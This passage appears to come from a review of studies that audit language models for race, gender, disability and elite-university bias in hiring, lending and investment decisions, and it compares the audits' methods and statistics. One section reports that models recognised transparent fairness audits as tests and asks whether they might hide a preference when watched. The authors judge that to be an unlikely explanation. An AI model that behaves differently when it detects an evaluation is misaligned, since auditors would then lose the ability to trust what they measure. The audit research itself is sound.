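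The models also divided $10,000 among several claimants. In the transparent version, the requests were identical apart from the names, and most models gave everyone the same amount almost every time. In the disguised version, the claimants also described different circumstances, which Lukk rotated among the groups so that no group had the more persuasive stories. Equal splits then became rare in tests that varied race, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise, because different stories leave more room for random differences, and these couldn't cancel out when Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction.

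In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two open-weight (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three closed (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). For each field, they paired each of 12 base profiles with the same 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated single profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

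The study found no reversal in any of the three fields. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones (margin of error 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage Lukk had found. Leaving out any single name changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations, so the results did not depend heavily on a few names.

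The order in which candidates were listed affected their rank at least as much as their names did. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher on average. This effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two was within the margin of error. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first would therefore measure the effect of position as well as race.

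The models also identified the transparent tests as tests. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the candidates differed only in name, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list, and 89% of their answers in their own words described such a test. The models also ranked these candidates equal every time.

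In Vohra and Ravikiran's comparison, the models also tied every group of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and labelled those requests fairness tests just as often. This suggests that models tend to treat near-identical applications equally, rather than that they hid a racial preference because they detected a test. Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split the money equally when the requests gave different reasons for needing it. Vohra and Ravikiran's comparison is fairer because a hobby, unlike a reason for needing money, isn't a plausible ground for giving someone more. Under either explanation, a transparent test gives little information about how a model ranks applicants who differ in many respects.

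The models mostly failed to detect the disguised tests, identifying only 2% as fairness tests when describing them in their own words. When a list of possible answers included "fairness test", they chose it for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of groups with no racial comparison, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Vohra and Ravikiran used different models and allowed ties in rankings. They argue that forcing models to rank claimants without ties may explain part of Lukk's reversal. When they reran Lukk's requests on their five models, both effects pointed in the original direction but were too uncertain to count as a replication. The hiring result is more relevant to profile scoring, and it gives no reason to expect a reversal.

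### How small a bias could the test have missed?

A test that finds no bias may have been too weak to detect it. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings had a standard error of 0.023 points, so they could detect a gap of about 0.064 points with that probability. For their original hiring rankings, the equivalent gap was 0.25 positions, nearly four times the penalty Lukk had reported, so those rankings alone could not have ruled out Lukk's result.

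After seeing this, they ranked another 12,000 candidates, which lowered the limit to 0.074 positions. They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 0.067 positions, the size of Lukk's penalty, and the data ruled out any penalty above 0.052. But this bound is for Black applicants in hiring, while Lukk's ranking penalty was for Asian claimants, so a penalty as large as Lukk's against Asian applicants is less firmly ruled out. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large for any group.

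Another check is a planted control, an artificial disparity of known size that the analysis should recover. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated the disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. The method thus works for large disparities but is unreliable at the sizes in dispute. A planted control also doesn't show whether the models noticed the names, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure.

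Their own audit also contained a mistake that is easy to make. In a side test of whether wording matters, one rewritten prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points. But the software that assigned names had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original prompt, compared with 3.39 for applications with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. Auditors should therefore check that the groups have equally good profiles in every subset of the data, not only in the full set.

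### Changing many details at once

Changing only the name on a profile shows whether a model scores two groups differently on average. It doesn't show whether other details in the profile affect the score differently for each group. A factorial test can show this, because it combines every value of one detail with every value of the others.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from profiles on Malt, the European freelance marketplace where the researchers work. They varied skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the site, education and other details, along with first names suggesting a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired each of the resulting 10,800 software developer profiles with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate the chance of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10. They ran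 each of the 172,800 combinations three times, and the score changed between runs in only 2.5% of them.

Because every detail varied independently, a regression (a statistical method) could estimate each one's separate effect on the score. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, no track record on the site by 1.2, the wrong technical skills by 0.7, and a bachelor's degree instead of a master's by 0.06. The average effects of a woman's or an Arab man's name were 0.002 and 0.001 points, indistinguishable from zero.

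Hoffmann and colleagues then allowed the value of each detail to differ between groups. A simplified version of the equation, with one detail, is:

score = α + θ × group + β × detail + φ × (group × detail)

Here, θ is the difference between the groups when the detail is at its best value, and φ is the extra penalty or allowance one group gets when it isn't. An Arab man with an ideal profile scored 0.026 points lower than a European man with the same profile. If both lacked experience, the penalty was 0.071 points smaller for the Arab man, so he scored 0.045 points higher. If both lacked a track record instead, the penalty was 0.068 points larger for him, so he scored 0.094 points lower. These differences can cancel out when scores are averaged.

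The effects seem too small to support Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. Even the 0.094-point penalty is only about 7% of a standard deviation, so it would matter mainly for freelancers very close to a cut-off.

Two further checks give reason for caution about the near-zero averages. Names and education affected the results more when the model ranked three freelancers at a time than when it scored them separately. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring test with writers of search-engine content, who are mostly women on the site, the model gave women significantly lower scores on average, so a result for software developers doesn't necessarily apply to another job.

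Factorial tests give unusual combinations of traits as much weight as common ones, so their averages describe only the invented profiles. The gap in a real applicant pool could be larger or smaller.

### Testing on real candidates

Using real applicants avoids this problem, and their later success or failure shows whether the scores are accurate. But the groups may differ in qualifications or in the jobs they apply for.

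*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose models with Eightfold's Match Score. The researchers all work for Eightfold, which has a commercial interest in the result. They used roughly 10,000 pairings of a real candidate with a job from 2023 and 2024, and the candidates had stated their own race or gender. Software removed names, locations and contact details before the résumés went to any model. A candidate passed if their score was at or above the model's median.

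The table shows Match Score and four of the nine other models. Accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
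| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the smallest racial disparities, though GPT-4o came closer to equal rates for men and women. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the other models' disparities to inherent bias, but their data can't establish this. GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. Some of these differences may reflect which jobs people applied for, as they acknowledge. An auditor would also need to compare candidates with similar records or run a paired-profile test to separate the two explanations.

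The accuracy comparison may also be flawed. Candidates counted as successful if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters could see Match Score when they made those choices, the score would have influenced the outcomes used to test it. Anzenberg and colleagues say they did not train Match Score on the test data, but that wouldn't prevent this problem. Recruiters may also have been biased, in which case a model that copied their choices would look accurate.

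The median is also a lenient cut-off. Because many candidates had the same score, about two-thirds of most racial groups passed on Match Score. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, the racial impact ratio of 0.957 would fall to about 0.85 at a cut-off that admitted 5% of the group with the highest pass rate. That would still be above 0.8, but an employer that interviews few applicants should ask for the ratio at its own cut-off.

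An auditor who has data on real outcomes can also compare how often a model wrongly rejects good candidates from each group. Requiring these error rates to be equal can conflict with requiring equal selection rates.

### When a model looks fair because it can't judge

A program that gave everyone 92 points would be useless for hiring, but it would pass every paired-profile test, with a gap of zero and an impact ratio of 1. Webster calls the real-world version of this problem the "Illusion of Neutrality".

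Webster tested 13 versions of eight chatbot services in 2025, using the free products that a manager might open in a browser. The first experiment was a paired-profile test with 18 names and three résumés, one each for jobs in finance, HR and fraud prevention. The second removed the names and submitted each résumé for all three jobs, to see whether the chatbots could recognise a mismatch.

For the HR job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR résumé 83 points, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. The fast version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok apparently gave high scores to almost any respectable career, which may be why it had seemed relatively unbiased in the first experiment.

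Webster then applied for the finance director's job with two résumés from the service industry. One described a good career as a waiter and barista. The other contained financial jargon in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés very low scores. The fast version of Grok and the slow version of Mistral's Le Chat rated the jargon-filled résumé higher. The jargon accounted for 99% of the variation in Grok's scores. Because those scores hardly varied between runs, the figure shows how consistent the effect was rather than how large.

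Webster's mismatch test used only three résumés, so its ranking of the chatbots is weak evidence about their general ability, and all the versions are now old. The problem with the test design remains, but an auditor can address it by adding pairs in which one candidate lacks a qualification that the job clearly requires. If the model scores both candidates the same, its equal treatment of men and women is no evidence that it is fair.

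## Do current models favour applicants by gender or race in hiring?

Most tests of models released since 2024 find small gaps, which more often favour women and Black applicants than men and White applicants. Economists find the opposite racial pattern when they test human employers. But there are exceptions, including a penalty for Black men in one large audit, and audits of the same model sometimes reach opposite conclusions.

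### The human baseline

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. A better résumé helped the White applicants considerably but did little for the Black ones, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026).

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. The gap within the same employer was 1.6 points in favour of White-sounding names, according to Gao and colleagues. An employer deciding whether to replace a human screener with a model should compare the model's gap with these figures as well as with zero.

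### An older result about a different kind of model

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) report a much more alarming figure in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A program can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description.

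Wilson and Caliskan added first names associated with Black or White men or women to 554 real résumés, all with the surname Williams. They compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, took the closest matches, and tested whether each group appeared equally often. White-associated names were favoured in 85.1% of the tests by race. Their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), adds that Black-associated names were favoured in 8.6% and neither in 6.3%. Female names were favoured in only 11.1% of the tests by gender. The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, so it measures how consistent the bias was rather than how large.

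The result doesn't describe current chat models. All three embedding models are based on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and were trained to match texts. A name affects their rankings because it is part of the text being matched. A chat model instead follows an instruction to judge the candidate, and has usually had further training to discourage discriminatory answers.

The figure also depended on how common the names were, and the group favoured in most tests could change when Wilson and Caliskan matched the frequency of Black and White names differently. Their result could still matter for recruiters who search a large database by similarity, because a person the search misses never reaches the chat model.

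### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

The largest comparison of chat models is the June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, which asked 14 models a yes-or-no question about phone interviews. The gender test left out Grok and used 48,048 pairs per model, twice as many as the race test.

In the table, a positive number means the model answered yes more often for White-named candidates or men, and a negative number means it did so more often for Black-named candidates or women. An asterisk marks gaps that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of models. Release dates are from Gao and colleagues, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a year later than they state.

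| Model | Released | Yes rate, race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
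| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

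GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-named candidates and the only one that clearly favoured men. Gao and colleagues point out that its racial gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points Kline and colleagues found among human employers. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so the acceptance rate for Black-named candidates was about 0.98 times the rate for White-named ones, compared with 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The relative gap is larger in rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for Black-named candidates and 8% for White-named ones.

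Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gap in the table, in favour of women. Its answer was yes for about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79 for men. This is the only result in the audit below the four-fifths threshold.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models moved from favouring White candidates to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as training methods matured. The OpenAI models fit this pattern, but the full list of models doesn't. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names. The two Llama models came out only four months apart but have very different racial gaps, so model size or another difference may matter as much as release date.

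Some models with gaps near zero still gave many profiles different answers under the two names. GPT-5.4-mini's answers differed in 7.4% of the racial pairs, almost equally in both directions. GPT-oss-120b was less consistent, and for about 45% of its yeses, the same profile got a no under the other name. Gao and colleagues used settings meant to remove randomness, but a hosted model's answers can still vary, and without repeated runs under the same name we can't tell how much of the disagreement the names caused. GPT-oss-120b's yes rate also differed between the tests, at 13% for race and 45% for gender, though the adverts and prompt were the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so I would put little weight on that model's results.

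The audit covers only entry-level American jobs, and the name was the only sign of race or gender. Each model answered in one word, whereas many real systems ask for a score and a written assessment. The GPT-5 models ran with hidden reasoning switched off. Most of the models are small or cheap versions rather than their developers' best, though an employer screening thousands of people might well choose a cheap one.

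### Why race and gender need to be tested together

Gao and colleagues report the racial gap for men and women combined, so their figures can't show whether a model treats Black men and Black women differently. An, Huang and colleagues tested this with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, and summarise the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They assigned experience, education and skills at random, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash score each résumé from 0 to 100.

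All five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If the four groups are the same size, Black applicants scored on average 0.07 points lower than White applicants. An audit by race alone would have missed most of the penalty for Black men, because the higher scores for Black women offset much of it.

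These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale. But with a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. By my calculation, that gives Black men an impact ratio of about 0.91 relative to Black women.

Gaebler and colleagues found a similar, moderate preference for women, but the models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones. The study used eight versions of each of the 801 Texas teaching applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers 11 models instead of eight and describes the preferences as slight. Its *Supplemental Material* reports that the resulting hiring rates differ by a few percentage points,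 with the largest differences at the strictest cut-offs.

*Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026), a newer audit, found even less bias. It first confirmed that the three current models it tested could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. It then tried to provoke bias by making candidates weaker, loosening the prompt and adding "culture fit" language. Differences by race and gender stayed very small under all these conditions, which is more reassuring than a single test that found no bias. The exception was the one open-weight model, which reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

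### Choosing between a man and a woman

The preference for women is larger when a model has to choose between candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He repeated each comparison with the names swapped, across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions.

In Rozado's test, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women by a statistically significant margin. An unbiased model would pick the same CV again after the names were swapped, so the woman would win once and the man once. To reach 56.9%, the share of pairs in which the woman won twice must exceed the share in which the man won twice by about 14 percentage points. Stating each candidate's gender outright raised women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with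 "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels, the preference disappeared.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had a clear preference for the first position. The other, a Gemini reasoning model, preferred the second. Swapping the names keeps this from creating a false gender gap, but an employer who lists candidates alphabetically could favour people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

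When the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only slightly higher (d = 0.09), and no single model's gap was statistically significant. If the models had picked the CV they would have rated higher, a gap of that size would have given women roughly 52 or 53% of the choices. So the side-by-side format itself seems to widen the gap. One likely reason is that Rozado's models had to choose between almost equally good candidates. Chen and Xiao's gap in Sydney looked severe but vanished once the models could declare a tie, and Rozado's might shrink too.

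Rozado also ran a broader experiment for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), 20 models chose between two people for outcomes such as a promotion, a university place or a layoff. The models picked women for 56.4% of the favourable outcomes, but men for only 51.3% of the unfavourable ones. If the models consistently judged women more capable, you would expect them to lay off noticeably more men. Racial differences were extremely small, and disappeared when names were the only sign of ethnicity.

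### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because three audits of GPT-3.5 Turbo got different results.

| Audit | What the model did | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no for entry-level jobs | White names favoured | Men favoured |
| An and colleagues | Scored fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 | Black men below White men, Black women above White women | Women favoured |
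| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants favoured | Women favoured |

At least two of these audits probably used the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gaebler and colleagues list theirs as the January 2024 update. Gao and colleagues give only the general name "GPT-3.5-turbo", which points to that same update according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page. They list a release date of May 2023, but this matches the day the model was added to OpenRouter, one of the services they used to access the models, so it may not indicate which version they tested. If they tested the January 2024 update, the only model in their audit labelled 2023 was running a 2024 update, which weakens their account of successive generations.

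*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

Some explanations for the three GPT-3.5 results can be ruled out, or nearly so. Gaebler and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they stopped asking for a written summary before the rating, left out the interview transcripts, reworded the prompt, or moved the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. An and colleagues found the preference for women in male-dominated occupations too, so it probably isn't explained by the large number of women in teaching.

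The remaining plausible causes are the form of the answer and differences in the names and profiles. In Gao and colleagues' version of the task, the model accepted nine candidates in ten, so the gap they found reflects which of the weakest candidates it rejected. The other two audits compared average scores across all candidates. A model could treat weak Black applicants more harshly and still give Black applicants higher scores on average. A simple test would be to have GPT-3.5 Turbo score Gao and colleagues' profiles from 0 to 100.

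Test results also depend on how group membership is signalled. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue chosen. This may help explain why Tan and colleagues found clear ethnic rankings in Singapore using hobbies and languages as cues, while many tests that use names find almost nothing.

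The job advert can also affect scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's gender or race and had six small open-weight models rate how well a job suited them. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and adverts with words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. The job titles also changed, such as from regional director to patient care coordinator, so the type of job may have affected the scores. The race test isolates the effect of wording better because the job titles stayed the same. In that test, phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates.

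*Minimal But Conditional* used similar language and found little racial bias. The size of Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models (only 3 to 8 billion parameters) and their use of an explicit demographic label could explain why their results differ. A further experiment identified the label as the main cause of those results. Tests based on names may therefore not apply to an employer whose database has a "sex" or "ethnicity" field.

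Newer models may also be less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in five models from 2026, and *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* reports that recent models show less bias by gender and race, though not by education. But test results go out of date quickly. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini, which several of these audits tested, on January 14, 2027, and none of the audits covers GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends.

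### Did developers overcorrect?

Several of these researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for bias against women and minorities. Developers first train a base model to predict text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, often including answers that avoid discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the gaps they found come from post-training, and An and colleagues list it as a possible source alongside the original training text.

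The consistency of the preference for women gives this explanation some support. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all in favour of women. But its hiring task covered only software engineering, and the paper suggests varying the occupation as one way to test the explanation. If ordinary stereotypes were responsible, models should favour men for traditionally male jobs.

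Rozado's study of 70 professions comes close to that test. The models favoured women in every profession, although the difference for carpenters could have been due to chance. This suggests that stereotypes are not the main cause. But the preference was stronger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), so stereotypes probably still have some influence.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing base models with post-trained ones. Each of the 9 base models and 20 post-trained models made 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 occupations. The table shows how strongly each trait affected the choice, with a positive number meaning that the trait helped the candidate.

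| Trait | Base models | Post-trained models | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.025 | 0.136 | 5.5 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.094 | 4.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.072 | 2.1 |
| Education | 0.021 | 0.133 | 6.4 |
| Work experience | 0.064 | 0.403 | 6.3 |
| Grade average | 0.134 | 0.477 | 3.6 |
| Technology skills | 0.094 | 0.494 | 5.3 |

The advantages for women and Black candidates are about five times as large after post-training, but the effects of education, experience and skills grew by similar factors. Race and gender therefore seem to have gained little or no weight relative to qualifications, so the larger advantages alone are not strong evidence of overcorrection. The base models probably chose more erratically, so everything in the profile influenced them less.

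Two other results in the table don't fit the overcorrection explanation well. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, so there was no bias against them to overcorrect. The penalty for disabled candidates was also larger in the post-trained models, whereas training that overshot in favour of disadvantaged groups would presumably have reduced it. Only ten of the 20 post-trained models had their own base version in the sample, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from comparing different models.

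*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also compared base and post-trained models and found much smaller changes. Post-training moved hiring results slightly towards Black candidates (+0.015) and women (+0.011), and away from people over 40 (−0.036). Among the base models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 disadvantaged Black candidates, while Ernie 4.5 and GLM 4 favoured them. Outside hiring, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training did little to change which groups models treat as more expert.

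I think post-training affects these gaps, but the evidence isn't strong enough to call the effect overcorrection. To test for overcorrection convincingly, researchers could post-train the same base model twice, leaving the examples about discrimination out of the data the second time, and run the same paired-profile test on both versions. If the preference for women appeared only in the version trained on those examples, overcorrection would be the best explanation. None of these studies did this, and an outside team would need a developer's training data to do it for a commercial model.

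### Age, disability and photographs

There is much less evidence on age, and it is mixed. *Monocultural Biases* found a shift against people over 40. *Minimal But Conditional* found a preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, but traced most of it to how the researchers had built the résumés. Age is hard to test separately from experience because older applicants normally have longer work histories. Adding 20 years of jobs to a résumé changes the applicant's experience as well as their age, while leaving those years blank creates a suspicious gap.

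*BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when asked whether they agreed with general statements about hiring younger or older people. This test did not have the models score applicants. *BiasLab* also cites a finding that ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced, so tests for age bias probably need to look at men and women separately.

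Disability lowered a candidate's chances in the few tests that examined it. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates with the same qualifications, background, race and gender, for jobs such as cashier and software developer. The models consistently favoured candidates who stated that they had no disability over both those who disclosed one and those who declined to answer. This setup resembles an application form more than a LinkedIn page, where people rarely declare that they have no disability.

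A profile is more likely to mention disability indirectly, for example through an award or a volunteer role. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked résumés with a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. An extra award should either help an applicant or make no difference. This result and the penalty in the base-model comparison are reason enough for an employer to test for disability bias. But *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a review of AI hiring, still describes the subject as underexamined.

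Photographs are the biggest gap in the evidence. Recruiters can see candidates' pictures on LinkedIn, and many current models can read images, but none of the audits described here showed a model a candidate's photo. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results from names may not carry over to photographs. The closest evidence is from software that analyses video interviews. The same review reports that a headscarf or objects in the background can change the personality score this software gives a candidate. A photo can reveal skin colour, approximate age, religious dress and some disabilities at once, so the audits don't cover what happens when a firm passes whole profile pages to a model.

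## Do models reward elite universities and penalise some countries?

Changing the university on a profile often moves a model's score more than changing the name, which usually has very little effect. The elite-education premium is the extra score or money a model gives an otherwise identical person who attended a highly ranked university. Facchini found this premium in every model tested between September 2025 and October 2026, although its size varied widely. The evidence on countries is thinner and less consistent, and some models favour people from poorer countries.

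### Six universities and one pitch

Facchini told each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, showed it a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and asked whether it would invest and how much, in euros. The only information about the founder was a name, the matching pronouns and a university. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, all in the top ten of a world reputation ranking. Their counterparts in the same countries were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology, all ranked between 201st and 300th.

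The audit ran three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total. The table shows the results for the language-learning pitch. The euro column gives the average extra amount for founders from elite universities, counting a refusal to invest as zero. The October column shows the results of repeating the September 2026 test five weeks later.

| Model | Tested in | Elite premium (€) | Elite premium (d) | Repeat in October 2026 (d) | Women's premium (d) |
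|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | 16,950 | 0.47 | – | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | September 2026 | 12,966 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 24,987 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | September 2025 | 32,141 | 0.42 | – | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | 21,051 | 0.41 | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 31,421 | 0.24 | – | 0.19 |
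| DeepSeek V4 Pro | September 2026 | 75,055 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 version | September 2025 | 24,084 | 0.23 | – | 0.07 |
| Mistral Large, 2025 version | September 2026 | 19,691 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 36,709 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The elite-university premium was positive in all 16 runs, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. GPT-4.1's premium of €16,950 in 2025 was roughly 14% of its average investment of about €121,000. In 14 of the runs, at least 34 of the 36 founder names received more money with an elite university than without one. In the other two runs, both of GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 and 24 names did.

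Women also received more than men in every run, which fits most of the hiring results. This gap was smaller than the elite premium in all but one run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an elite university added about €51,600 less for women than for men, probably because the model already funded so many women that an elite university could change fewer decisions. Results by the founder's origin are much less reliable because each origin group had so few names. Leaving out one name reversed an origin gap in 13 of the 16 runs, although only small gaps reversed.

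For GPT-4.1, Facchini also broke the premium down by country. In 2025, Harvard was worth €29,269 more than Utah, Oxford €16,986 more than Sussex, and Tsinghua only €4,596 more than Harbin. A year later, the American premium had fallen to €17,629, while the other two had barely changed. The premium for a high rank was therefore much smaller in China than in the United States, even though all three elite universities were in the same top ten. But Facchini compared only one pair of universities per country, so the difference may come from these particular universities. For example, GPT-4.1 may associate Harbin with strong engineers.

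The premium also doesn't depend on the language-learning pitch. In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on that pitch and five others: delivery-routing software, automated bookkeeping, energy-saving sensors for buildings, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and averaged d = 0.49. It was statistically significant in 33 of them under the stricter test described below, and the three exceptions were all from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the largest premium across the pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. Facchini ran the pitches in the same order for every model, so some of this variation may come from when the calls were made.

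### How quickly does an audit go out of date?

Companies that use a model through a provider's servers specify the version they want with an identifier in each request. Facchini sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 under the same identifier in 2025 and 2026, and the elite premium fell from d = 0.47 to d = 0.37. Five weeks later it was 0.38, a change about one-tenth as large.

The drop is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate piece of evidence. A stricter test compares the 36 names instead of individual calls. Under that test, a change this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, before any correction for the nine effects Facchini compared. The table shows the main results.

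| Result | Survives the name-level test, after correction? |
|---|---|
| Founders from elite universities receive more | Yes, in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch |
| GPT-4.1's overall pattern of effects changed within a year | Yes (one joint test of all nine effects) |
| GPT-4.1's elite premium fell | No |
| GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared | No |
| Successor models' overall patterns differed from their predecessors' | Yes, in all four pairs |
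| DeepSeek's elite premium grew from V3.1 to V4 Pro | Yes |
| The elite premium changed between OpenAI's, Google's or Mistral's models | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium grew within five weeks | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium halved within five weeks | No |

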